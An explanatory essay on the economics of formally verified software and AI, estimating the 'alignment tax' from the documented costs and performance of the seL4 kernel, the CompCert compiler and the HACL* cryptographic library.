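# Could formally verified AI compete economically with unverified AI?

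## What is being verified, and how to count the cost

Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that a system meets its specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must do. Engineers mostly gain confidence in software by testing it on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. Researchers have formally verified an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack. However, Kleppmann (2025) observed in *Prediction* that industrial engineers seldom use the method, even for aircraft or medical-device software, because the proofs require so much skilled labour.

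Some AI researchers would like to build AI systems on such proofs. Whether a developer who pays for them could compete with one who doesn't depends a good deal on which part of the system the proofs cover and which costs the comparison includes.

### One small program

Take a fragment of C that compares two whole numbers and divides the smaller by the larger:

`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

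The example comes from the paper *seL4*, which reports the 2009 verification of an operating-system kernel of that name. Two tests, one with inputs 4 and 2 and the other with 8 and 16, run every line and take both branches without an error. But the program divides by zero when the inputs are 0 and −1, or −1 and 0. The paper counts these two bugs, but an attempt at a proof would also reveal another kind. Dividing the most negative integer by −1 gives a result one too large for the variable to hold, and the C standard doesn't define what happens next.

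Suppose the specification is that the program always finishes without an arithmetic error. The programmer states this in a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking proofs (Isabelle, Rocq and Lean are the best known). For each division, the programmer must prove that the divisor is not zero and that the quotient does not overflow. In the first branch, the only known fact is that x is less than y, which does not imply that y is nonzero. The programmer therefore cannot complete the proof for the division in that branch, which is where the bug is.

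The programmer can then add a check to the code, or narrow the specification to positive inputs. The proof for positive inputs takes a few lines. In the first branch, y is greater than x, which is greater than zero, so y is not zero. In the second, x is positive by assumption. No quotient is too large, because there are no negative numbers. For 32-bit integers, this proof covers about 4.6 × 10^18 pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 146 years.

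The verified program is still useless for most purposes. Whole-number division discards the remainder, so for positive inputs the program returns 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Someone who wants the ratio of 8 to 16 gets 0 instead of one half. The proof that no arithmetic error occurred is still valid, because the specification doesn't constrain the value of z. The program would also satisfy a stricter specification that required z to be the smaller number divided by the larger, rounded down, but the answer would still be 0. Only someone who knows what the program is for can catch this problem.

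A proof also depends on a trusted base of things assumed to be correct, which includes the specification, the mathematical model of the programming language and the hardware, and the proof checker. The seL4 team at first assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct. A later proof removed the assumption about the compiler, but according to the project's website, the proof of confidentiality still excludes timing channels, meaning leaks through how long an operation takes. The mark that appears beside an accepted theorem in Lean is meaningful, according to Lean's reference manual, only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning and the developers of any imported libraries were honest.

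### Why a proof is cheap to check and dear to find

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker goes through the list once, and the program that does this can be very small. The seL4 team estimated that an independent checker for their proof would take a few hundred lines of code. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) puts the trusted core of a modern proof assistant at a few thousand lines. De Moura has a stake in proof assistants, having created Lean, but outsiders can read a program of that size in full and write their own version as a cross-check.

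Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If a proof has twenty steps and each step offers ten plausible moves, a blind search faces 10^20 possible routes, while the checker has only twenty steps to inspect. People do not search blindly, but much of their labour goes into invariants, which are statements that must stay true the whole time a program runs, such as that every backward link in a linked list points to the right entry. Someone has to think of the invariant and then show that no operation in the program can break it, including operations that seem unrelated to the list. A program with many interacting parts can therefore take far more work to verify than a longer one whose parts are largely independent.

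This asymmetry suits language models. Kleppmann points out that it hardly matters if a model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. A wrong guess wastes only computing time. People still have to read the specification. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes this as checking the short, readable end of an argument while the machine checks the long, mechanical end.

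A readable specification can be very short. De Moura reports an experiment in which a general-purpose AI model rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The model then proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, at every compression level, for any input under a gigabyte. The theorem fits in a few lines, but it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a pair of programs that stored the data and read it back would also satisfy it. Where a property is hard to put into a formula, de Moura recommends writing a slow program so simple that it is obviously correct, and using that as the specification for the fast one. This works for compression, but it is less clear what such a program would be for a chatbot.

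### Three things "verified AI" can mean

Imagine an AI assistant that reads a firm's invoices and pays them. Proofs could attach to it in three quite different places.

The verified software layer consists of proofs about ordinary programs that run the AI, contain it, or are written by it. The payment program, for example, might come with a proof that it never sends a payment over $10,000 without a human signature, whatever text the AI produces. This is a strong guarantee for the user, because nobody has to understand the AI to rely on it. The seL4 proof already has this form. It makes no assumptions about how programs running on the kernel behave, so its guarantees hold whether those programs are benign, buggy or malicious. The weakness is that the proof covers only the stated rule, so an assistant could still pay a fraudulent $18,000 bill in two payments of $9,000.

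The verified network layer consists of proofs about the neural network itself, the large learned function that turns an input into an output. Suppose the assistant contains a network that scores invoices for signs of fraud. A proof at this layer might establish that, for all invoices in some stated range, raising the amount while leaving everything else unchanged never lowers the score. This rules out one kind of blind spot, but it doesn't show that the network catches fraud. That property is hard even to state, because nobody can write a formula over the network's inputs that defines a fraudulent invoice, which is much of the reason for training a network in the first place.

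Verified behaviour, the most ambitious layer, consists of proofs that the AI's actions keep the outside world within stated limits, such as that the assistant's payments never leave the firm unable to pay its staff. Proving this requires a mathematical model of the firm's customers, bank and wage bill as well as its software. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) divide the work into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that certifies the AI against both, and they argue that such systems could plausibly remain competitive with AI that carries no guarantee. The guarantee depends on the world model. If the model omits the possibility that the bank freezes the account, the proof can be valid and the firm can still be unable to pay its staff.

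So a company could truthfully advertise "formally verified AI" after verifying any one of these, but what the customer gets would depend greatly on which one. Most people who want safe AI want a promise about its behaviour. The kernel, the compiler and the compression library all belong to the software layer, and a cost measured there can't be applied to the other two layers without an argument for doing so.

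### The alignment tax

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost of a system made safe in this way, compared with an unsafe one that does the same job. The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* stresses that this cost includes developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to skip the safety work, to the point where a system made safe loses all of its performance and the choice is between unsafe AI and none.

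The idea predates the name. In *aligning adds time*, a page from 2017, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than a rival cutting every corner, or two more years, whichever was less, even if both had the same ideas and computers. He argued mostly by analogy, citing examples such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA code that was almost free of bugs but cost 100 times as much per line as usual. NASA achieved this through repeated review and sign-off, so the figure shows what extreme care can cost but is little evidence of what proofs would cost.

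The earliest use of the phrase recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. In a comment on Christiano's post of the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah noted that the tax there applies to alignment and not to competence. Proofs contribute to both, since a verified payment program is safer and better made, so it seems simplest to count their whole cost.

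By 2022, companies building the models were using the term in their papers. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) warned that developers might not adopt any technique with a high tax, and presented its own method, training on people's ratings of the model's answers, as a low-tax one. Jan Leike, who worked on that project, later split the tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Leike roughly guessed that aligning the model had cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The market easily accepted this expense because most customers preferred the aligned version. But Leike also thought that being even 10% more expensive than a competitor might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers. This is a judgement about markets, not a measurement,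 but it gives some idea of how small a tax has to be when customers see no benefit from it.

### The bill

For a verified system, the cost over its working life is:

verified cost = code + specification + first proof + (repair per change × number of changes) + slower running + delay − losses avoided

and the tax follows from it:

tax = (verified cost − unverified cost) / unverified cost

"Code" covers ordinary programming and testing, including for later changes, and both developers pay for it. "Repair" means making a proof valid again after someone changes the program, the specification or the tools. Repair recurs as long as the software is in use, so it can cost more than the first proof if the system changes weekly.

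Slower running is what Leike calls a performance tax. Leike suggests measuring it by how much extra computing the safer system needs to match the other system's results. If the safer system must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax on running it is 100%.

Delay is listed separately because money cannot always make up for it. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) separates competition on performance, cost and date, and imagines a race in which the first system past some threshold takes everything. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but 100 days late, loses that race. In a slower, more ordinary market, the same delay means a few months of missed sales. The formula suits the ordinary market but understates the cost of delay in a race.

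The last term is the most open to dispute. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs have been expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because users rather than developers bear much of the damage. Heartbleed, a single error in the OpenSSL security library, went unnoticed for two years and, by de Moura's account, cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars. Whoever wrote the faulty code would have paid very little of that.

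A hypothetical example shows how the terms interact. A firm spends $1,000,000 over five years on an unverified program and changes it 20 times. The last column covers the case where AI cuts the price of proofs and repairs by 90% and changes nothing else.

| Invented figures, in dollars | Unverified | Verified, proofs by hand | Verified, proofs at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
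| Specification | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| First proof | 0 | 1,500,000 | 150,000 |
| Repair, 20 changes | 0 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Slower running | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Delay | 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Losses avoided | 0 | −600,000 | −600,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Tax | | 200% | 20% |

Once proofs are cheap, the specification costs as much as the first proof and all the repairs together, and delay costs more than either. The tax also starts to depend heavily on who bears the losses that verification prevents, and on how large they are. If they fall on users, the developer saves nothing by preventing them, and the tax with cheap proofs rises from 20% to 80%. If the developer bears them and they come to $900,000 instead of $600,000, the tax is −10% and verification pays for itself. De Moura expects something like this last case, and calls it outdated to think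 of verification as a tax, because proofs will replace months of testing and so bring products out sooner. This forecast assumes that AI will produce verified software as easily as unverified software.

The tax can also rise while the dollar cost of verification falls, because AI makes unverified code cheaper too. If the code in the last column cost only $50,000, verification would add $200,000. That is a tenth of what it added when people wrote the proofs by hand, but the tax would have doubled from 200% to 400%.

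The effect of a tax on total cost also depends on how much of that total it applies to. Leike gives the example of alignment work that makes up 1% of the cost of a new AI system. A 1,000% tax on that work would bring it to only 11% of the original total. Similarly, if the firm's program were 1% of the budget for a larger AI product, the 200% tax of the hand-written proofs would add 2% to the whole budget.

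## The seL4 kernel and the cost of a first proof

In 2009, a team at NICTA, a government-funded Australian research institute, verified the operating-system kernel seL4. Of all proofs about working software, this one has the best-documented cost. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so nothing protects the rest of the machine from its faults. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers moved as much as they could out of the kernel, including device drivers, which run as ordinary programs. The kernel keeps only basic jobs such as managing memory, passing messages between programs and checking permissions, and has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page kept by the Trustworthy Systems research group, the 2009 proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and leaves out the assembly and start-up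 code.

### What the team proved

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, but not how. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. To produce it, the team wrote a working prototype in Haskell and translated it automatically into the proof assistant Isabelle. The third description is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand from the prototype because a Haskell program needs supporting software that is much bigger than the kernel and hard to verify.

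Refinement proofs link the three. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes refinement as a correspondence between a high-level description and a more detailed one. Here it means that the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows. Suppose the specification requires only that the kernel pick some program that is ready to run. C code that always picks the ready program that has waited longest refines this specification, but C code that sometimes picks a program still waiting for data does not. The theorem rules out crashes, buffer overflows and null-pointer errors in the verified code, but it does not show that the specification describes a secure kernel.

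The team later proved security properties, starting with integrity, which means that a program cannot change data it has no permission to write. They proved this for the short abstract specification, and refinement extended the result to the C code. The work took 7.4 person-months, which the team thought was about a tenth of what a proof directly about the source code would have taken.

Confidentiality was harder, because refinement does not always preserve it. In the example above, the C code could choose between two ready programs based on a secret, and a program that noticed which one ran first would learn something about the secret. The specification allows either choice, so the refinement proof would still hold. The team therefore spent 18.5 person-months removing such choices from the specification and updating the existing proofs, 1.8 on the scheduler, and 20.4 on the confidentiality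 proof.

### Where the person-years went

In Klein and colleagues' breakdown of the effort, the figures for the optimised message path, the security proofs and the configuration language come from weekly records, and the rest are the team's rough estimates.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9.0 |
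| The two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8.0 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3.0 |
| **Kernel and first proof** | **22.7** |
| Proof of an optimised message path | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C | 2.0 |
| Language for configuring systems, with its proof | 2.0 |
| **Everything** | **31.2** |

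The specifications took half a person-year, against 11 for the proofs. Most of the work went into invariants, because almost every part of a microkernel can affect every other part. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first proof step, or about 6.4 person-years, which is nearly three times as long as it took to design and program the kernel.

Some of this labour replaced debugging. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. In one of them, the code checked for a waiting interrupt by comparing a value with zero, although the chip reports "none" as 255. The first proof step led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of which fixed design errors.

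Other accounts give 25 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, reached 25 person-years by including exploratory work and models that the team never used. Programs generated some of the 200,000 lines. People wrote 165,000, according to microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, who led the research group.

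With the tools already built, the team expected a second kernel of this kind to take only 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. That forecast was for people who had just spent years learning how to do the work, so a new team would probably need more.

### Dollars per line

The published costs range from $127 to $700 per line of code, partly because they cover different work and assume different labour costs. In 2010 Klein put the cost at about $700 per line for all 25 person-years, and under $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel proof. In 2014 Klein and colleagues put it at $362 per line for the full 22.7 person-years, including tools. The 2014 total covers about a tenth less labour, but its cost per line is almost 50% lower. For 8,700 lines, the 2010 figure implies about $244,000 per person-year and the 2014 figure about $139,000.

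| Work counted | Cost per line, 2010 rate | Cost per line, 2014 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $700 | $362 |
| Without reusable tools | under $350 | about $218 |
| A repeat by the same team | about $230 | $127 |

The $218 figure comes from subtracting the nine person-years spent on tools from the 2014 total. Heiser's microkerneldude post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost at under $400 without one-off tools. But it cites the 2014 paper, whose $362 includes the tools, so the post seems to overstate the project's cost.

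The security proofs added $78 a line. In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) estimated that similar work could by then be done for about $200 a line, which they called comparable to the cost of low-assurance software. The white paper came from NICTA and General Dynamics, a defence contractor that planned to build products on seL4, so both had an interest in a low figure.

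### Compared with what?

A tax needs an unverified system to compare with, and the choice changes the answer more than the choice of dollar rate does. The lowest baseline is the 2.2 person-years that the team spent on the kernel without its proof. SLOCCount, a program that estimates effort from the number of lines, puts an ordinary kernel of seL4's size at 4 person-years. The highest baseline is Pistachio, an unverified microkernel of the same family, which took a team in Karlsruhe about 6. Dividing the published efforts gives these taxes:

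| Verified seL4 | Against its own code (2.2) | Against the SLOCCount estimate (4) | Against Pistachio (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, 22.7 person-years | 930% | 470% | 280% |
| Without tools, 13.7 | 520% | 240% | 130% |
| Estimated repeat, 8 | 260% | 100% | 33% |

Most of the ratios people quote fit somewhere in this table. Heiser wrote in a 2016 post that seL4 cost two to three times as much as Pistachio, a tax of 100–200%, which matches the comparison without tools. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of verification at about five times that of good traditional engineering, close to the ratio of the full project to the SLOCCount estimate. A 2012 article gave a factor of 25. Toby (2015), a team member writing on the seL4 mailing list, could see how someone might reach that figure, since the project was then quoting 25 person-years and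 a simple teaching kernel might take one. But Toby thought it meaningless to compare the effort for verified software with that for rubbish.

The 930% figure accurately describes what happened in 2009, but it overstates the overhead for later projects because it includes work on tools they can reuse. It also treats the 2.2 person-year kernel as finished, although the proof went on to find 144 defects in the C code. The comparison with Pistachio, on the other hand, understates the overhead. seL4 compares well partly because its programmers worked so fast, which Klein and colleagues attribute to the Haskell prototype. They recommend such a prototype even for projects that plan no verification, so a competitor could use one without doing the proof.

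The fairest comparison for a second kernel is probably between the effort of repeating the verified project and the effort of writing seL4's code and debugging it in the ordinary way. If the debugging took another two person-years, the tax would be about 90%. Nobody has measured how long that debugging would take, but for an expert team the tax seems likely to be between 33% and 260%, not counting any work to keep the proof valid as the kernel changes.

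Verified software can even look cheaper than certified software. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, has seven levels, and an industry rule of thumb puts the sixth at $1,000 per line for design, implementation and certification. At that rate seL4 would have cost $8.7 million, whereas the project actually cost roughly $3 million or $6 million, depending on the labour rate. (The team's 2009 paper gave the rule as $10,000 per line, which the team later called a typo.) Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because certification mostly concerns security rather than full correctness and involves much besides verification. The seL4 figures also include no certification costs. Very few products need the sixth level, so most developers are competing with software that is neither verified nor certified.

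These ratios don't include the verified kernel's slower performance. In 2014, it took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for OKL4, a related kernel, and 188 for the fastest unverified version of seL4. It therefore took 10–20% longer on the operation that matters most in a microkernel. The longest possible wait before the kernel responded to an interrupt was also about ten times what the team thought achievable. To shorten it, they would have had to let the kernel pause partway through more of its operations, which would have required extra invariants, most of them hard and laborious to prove.

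### How the cost grows with size

All of this describes one system of one size, but researchers at NICTA also used seL4's records to study how the cost would change with size. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, compared the kernel's operations and found that specification length rose in step with code length. Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) studied nine seL4-related projects and found that effort, in person-weeks, rose in step with lines of proof.

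The steep growth is in the size of the proof relative to the size of the specification. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) measured 15,018 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, with about 215,000 lines of proof between them. It found that proof size grew with the square of statement size. A statement's size was the number of distinct definitions needed to write it, including the definitions used inside other definitions. A proof's size included the proofs of all the lemmas it relied on.

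*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) gives an informal reason why proofs tend to grow faster than code. If a proof must show that each of *k* lines of code preserves each of *n* properties, the proof needs about *n* × *k* lines. A larger program usually has more properties to preserve, so *n* increases along with *k*.

The square law is far from exact. Depending on the project, it accounted for between 15% and 85% of the variation in proof size. This rose to between 73% and 94% once the researchers ignored definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. That correction is reasonable for explaining finished proofs but less useful for predicting the cost of new ones, because nobody knows for certain which definitions a proof will use until it is written. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on a public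 library of 215 Isabelle developments. About half fitted poorly or had too little data. Software verification fitted best, but even there the multiplier on the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, so a curve fitted to one project can't be used to estimate the cost of another.

With those cautions, the law implies that proofs for a kernel ten times as large as seL4 and just as entangled would take 100 times the effort, or 1,100 person-years instead of 11, not counting tools. At the 2014 rate, that is about $153 million, or $1,750 per line instead of $175. If the programming effort grew only tenfold, from 2.2 to 22 person-years, the proofs would cost 50 times as much as the code instead of 5 times. Certification would then be cheaper than proof, if the $1,000-per-line rule of thumb still held at that size.

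The increase may be less severe in practice, because the fitted curves also contain slower-growing terms. For a formal model of a Java-like language, Blanchette and colleagues estimated proof size as 0.12*x*² + 16.48*x* + 283, where *x* is the size of the statement. By that estimate, a statement of size 100 needs about 3,100 lines of proof and one of size 1,000 needs about 137,000, which is 44 times as many. Purely quadratic growth would make it 100 times as many.

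Dividing the system into independent parts would help more. Under the square law, each of ten equal modules takes a hundredth as much effort to verify as the whole system, so all ten take a tenth. That reduces the 1,100 person-years to 110, the same effort per line as seL4. Heiser makes this argument on microkerneldude but calls it vastly over-simplified, since the modules' specifications will add up to more than the original and someone has to prove that the modules work together. He also doesn't think it would reduce the effort for seL4 itself, because a microkernel's designers have already taken out everything that separates easily.

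Another way around the problem is to leave most of the system unverified. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two classified networks and must never let information pass between them. It runs copies of Linux, each about a million lines long, on top of seL4. A manager program of about 2,000 lines wipes and replaces one copy whenever the user switches networks. If the kernel isolates the Linux copies properly, the device's security depends only on the manager and the kernel. The team had not finished the proofs when Klein wrote, but the design keeps the code that needs proving small while the rest grows. An AI program could replace Linux in this design if isolation is enough to guarantee the required property.

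The same growth makes the proof-to-code ratio a poor measure of progress. seL4 has about 19 lines of hand-written proof per line of C, and some later systems have 5 to 10. Heiser objects that the ratio doesn't account for how much each specification requires. For example, it is fairly easy to prove that a sorting routine puts a list of numbers in order, and considerably harder to prove that the output also contains the same numbers, each as many times as before. The code is identical, but the second proof is longer, so its ratio is worse. Among the six systems Heiser compares, seL4 has the longest specification.

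### The 2016 forecast

In the 2016 post, Heiser predicted that verified software would cost no more than ordinary software within "a few years". He based the prediction on Cogent, a programming language from the same research group. Cogent's compiler turns a program into C and also generates a proof that the C is correct, so people only have to prove that the Cogent program meets its abstract specification. The step that Cogent automates took 3 of the 11 person-years spent on the seL4 proof. Cogent programs are also easier to reason about than C, and Heiser expected the two advantages together to save a third to a half of the work.

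The group tried it on BilbyFs, a file system for flash memory, and verified two of its operations. One took 5,700 lines of proof for 300 lines of code, and the other took 1,800 for 200. The work took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, 57% less than the 1.4 for seL4.

This is weaker evidence for Cogent than it looks. The two operations total 500 lines, and seL4 has about 17 times as many. If effort grows with the square of size, as Heiser also believes, a program this small should take much less effort per line in any language. Heiser acknowledged that small pieces of code could not support much of a conclusion. The larger operation still had 19 lines of proof per line of code, about the same as seL4. The group's Cogent file systems also used about twice as much processor time as versions written by hand in C, though Heiser expected a better compiler to fix that.

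Cheaper proofs alone would not make verified software cheaper than ordinary software. If verified software costs two to three times as much, the proof adds 100–200% to the cost. Heiser thought Cogent had at least halved that addition, but halving it still leaves verified software 50–100% more expensive. Even free proofs would only make the costs equal, unless they also saved money elsewhere. Heiser mentions that Pistachio's cost excludes later bug-hunting, where the saving may lie, but he gives no figure for it.

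By 2025 Heiser had become much less optimistic about kernels. In the later post he wrote that nothing truly like seL4 is likely to be verified at significantly lower cost any time soon, and he gave automatic solvers "a snowball's chance in hell" of handling something so complex in the near future. By his rough curves, such solvers might need about a fifth as much proof text, but they work only for simpler specifications. The 2016 argument could still hold for file systems and other software that divides into parts more easily. Neither post covers proofs written by language models, which would reduce the labour without requiring anyone to adopt a new programming language.

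## Verified code in commercial use, from CompCert to Amazon

The seL4 cost figures don't show whether anyone would choose verified software over an unverified alternative, but some companies have. Engineers compile reactor safety code with a verified compiler, Firefox uses verified arithmetic to set up encrypted connections, and Amazon has replaced part of its cryptographic library with verified assembly code that runs up to twice as fast. These companies wanted fewer bugs, but several also got faster software, and some use proofs that other people paid for.

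### A compiler for people who had turned optimisation off

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and most also optimise the program, rewriting it to run faster. A faulty compiler can silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one. Any proof about the source code then no longer applies to what the machine runs.

CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof written in Rocq. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a refinement proof like seL4's: if the source program never does anything undefined, the compiled program can do only what the source program allows. The proof doesn't cover programs that do something undefined, such as writing past the end of an array.

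By 2009 the project had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines. That count includes the compiler itself, because Leroy wrote most of it in Rocq's own programming language. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines, definitions of the programming languages 10%, and proof 76%. That is about 5.4 lines of proof per line of compiler, compared with 19 per line of C for seL4. By 2016 the total was 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016), less than half of the 13.7 person-years that seL4 took, not counting work on its tools.

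One reason is that a compiler, unlike a microkernel, divides easily into parts. In 2009 CompCert had 14 passes, each of which made a small change to the program. Leroy could prove each pass correct separately, in 1,500 to 3,000 lines, and it was then trivial to show that correct passes run in sequence make a correct compiler.

Leroy also avoided some of the hardest proofs. For example, to decide which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers, the compiler solves a puzzle like colouring a map so that no two neighbours match. The usual method is hard to prove correct, so CompCert runs an unverified version and checks the answer with a small verified program, which stops the compilation if two neighbours have the same colour. A bug in the unverified part can therefore make CompCert fail, but can't make it produce wrong code.

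CompCert's proof held up well under testing. In a 2011 study, researchers generated random C programs and looked for compilers that crashed or translated them wrongly. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, and found bugs in every compiler they tried. In CompCert, they found six bugs that produced wrong code, all in a part without a proof, which Leroy then partly replaced with verified code. They also found an error in CompCert's formal model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. But after about six years of processor time, they had found none of the optimisation bugs in CompCert that affected all the other compilers.

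Code compiled with CompCert runs slower than code optimised by GCC, an unverified compiler. In Leroy's 2009 benchmarks, CompCert's code took 7% longer to run than GCC's at GCC's first optimisation level and 12% longer at its second. In 2016 the gap was about 10%, 15% and 20% at levels one, two and three. CompCert's developers chose these small benchmark suites, and the gap can be wider on other programs. According to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), engineers adapted the formally verified seL4 kernel for CompCert and found the result too slow. Every new optimisation needs its own proof, so CompCert tends to get optimisations later than its competitors, if at all. Most software developers encounter compiler bugs so rarely that avoiding them wouldn't justify a 10–20% slowdown.

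CompCert makes sense for developers who can't use an ordinary compiler's optimisations anyway. MTU, which makes diesel engines for the emergency generators at nuclear power plants, used to compile its engine-control software with optimisation switched off, partly because the optimiser might introduce errors. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that switching to CompCert, with optimisation on, cut the calculated worst-case processor load by 28% and the worst-case use of stack memory by about 40%. Some of them work for AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, but the improvement is plausible, because CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code in the 2009 benchmarks. CompCert therefore reduces performance by 10–20% for an ordinary developer but improves it for MTU.

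MTU also expected to save on maintenance. Whenever someone found a new bug in the old compiler, MTU's engineers had to work out whether it affected them, and sometimes had to change their code and review checklists. With CompCert, they still ran a commercial-style test suite on the steps that the proof doesn't cover, and used another tool to compare the finished program with CompCert's output.

A proof can save money more directly through certification. AbsInt announced in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* that CompCert had qualified in early 2026 for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 airliners. For the first time, developers of critical avionics could claim certification credit for their choice of compiler. This credit lets them replace some tests of the compiled program with checks on the source code. AbsInt gave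 no figure for the saving.

A verified compiler can catch up on speed where a customer has a reason to pay for the work. Framatome, which builds reactor protection systems, generates C code from engineers' diagrams and compiles it with CompCert. The generated code spends much of its time copying small groups of signals, and CompCert compiled these copies badly. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes an extension to a research version of the compiler that merges neighbouring copies and moves more bytes at a time, so that a nine-byte block can take two four-byte copies and a one-byte copy instead of nine separate ones. On 82 processors, the functions that read in signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.90 times as fast once the code generator also put the signals in a convenient order. The change also reduced the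 amount of code that must be trusted without proof, because a proved step replaced most of a complicated unproved one. The speedup applies only to those functions, not the whole system, and Framatome has not yet put the change into its product.

None of these companies paid for the original proof. A French government research agency supported Leroy's work, and AbsInt sells the compiler along with help for certification. At seL4's 2014 labour rate of $139,000 per person-year, six person-years cost about $834,000. A company that needed the compiler for one product would have to pay the full amount, but if 100 products shared the compiler, the cost would be $8,340 per product.

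### Cryptography in Firefox and Linux

Cryptographic code has an unusually clear specification, because a published standard defines mathematically what each routine must compute. Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues described HACL\*, a library of such routines, in their 2017 paper *HACL∗*. They wrote it in F\*, a language that sends most proof steps to an automatic solver, and then translated it into C. They proved that the code never accesses memory it shouldn't, that it computes what the standard specifies, and that it never branches on a secret or uses one to choose a memory address. The last property prevents some attacks that learn secrets by timing the program.

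The specifications total 801 lines. The code and proofs total about 23,000 lines, which produce 7,225 lines of C. Simple routines such as the hash function SHA-256 took about a person-week each and needed roughly two lines of proof per line of code. Routines that use arithmetic on very large numbers took several person-months and needed up to six lines of proof per line of code.

HACL\* contains almost as much C as the 7,500 lines verified in seL4, but the work probably took no more than a person-year or two, compared with 11 for the seL4 proof. This comparison somewhat overstates HACL\*'s advantage, because its line count includes several copies of the same arithmetic, which the team proved once and specialised automatically. The team also had to trust more, including the F\* checker, the automatic solver and the translator to C, and the figures exclude the effort of building those tools.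 Still, most of the difference probably comes from the kind of software, since a hash function and an encryption routine hardly interact.

Even experts make mistakes in large-number arithmetic. A 255-bit number doesn't fit into one machine word, so programs store it in several pieces and put off carrying from one piece to the next, because carrying is slow. Someone adding 57 and 68 by hand could likewise write down "11 tens and 15 units" and carry only at the end. This works until a piece runs out of room, which may happen for only a tiny fraction of inputs, so random tests can miss it. Adam Langley, who wrote a widely used implementation of the key-exchange method Curve25519, reported in 2014 that it skipped a necessary step of this kind. Langley then tried to prove that such bugs were absent, but gave up because even addition was too hard to prove correct with the tools of the time.

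Zinzindohoué and colleagues based their version on Langley's and completed the proof. While doing so, they noticed unnecessary carries elsewhere in Langley's code. Removing them saved about 3,400 processor cycles per key exchange and made the code 2.2% faster. A programmer without a proof could have removed the same carries, but would have had little way of knowing that it was safe.

Whether the library as a whole is fast depends on what it is compared with. OpenSSL, the most widely used cryptographic library, has both portable C code and assembly code that experts have hand-tuned for particular processors. The figures below are processor cycles per byte on an Intel machine, and the last two columns show the extra time the verified code needs.

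| Routine | HACL\* (verified C) | OpenSSL in C | OpenSSL in assembly | Tax against C | Tax against assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 13.43 | 16.11 | 7.77 | −17% | 73% |
| SHA-512 | 8.09 | 10.34 | 5.28 | −22% | 53% |
| ChaCha20, ordinary version | 6.37 | 7.84 | 1.24 | −19% | 414% |
| ChaCha20, vector version | 2.87 | 7.84 | 1.24 | −63% | 131% |
| Poly1305 | 2.19 | 2.16 | 0.67 | 1% | 227% |

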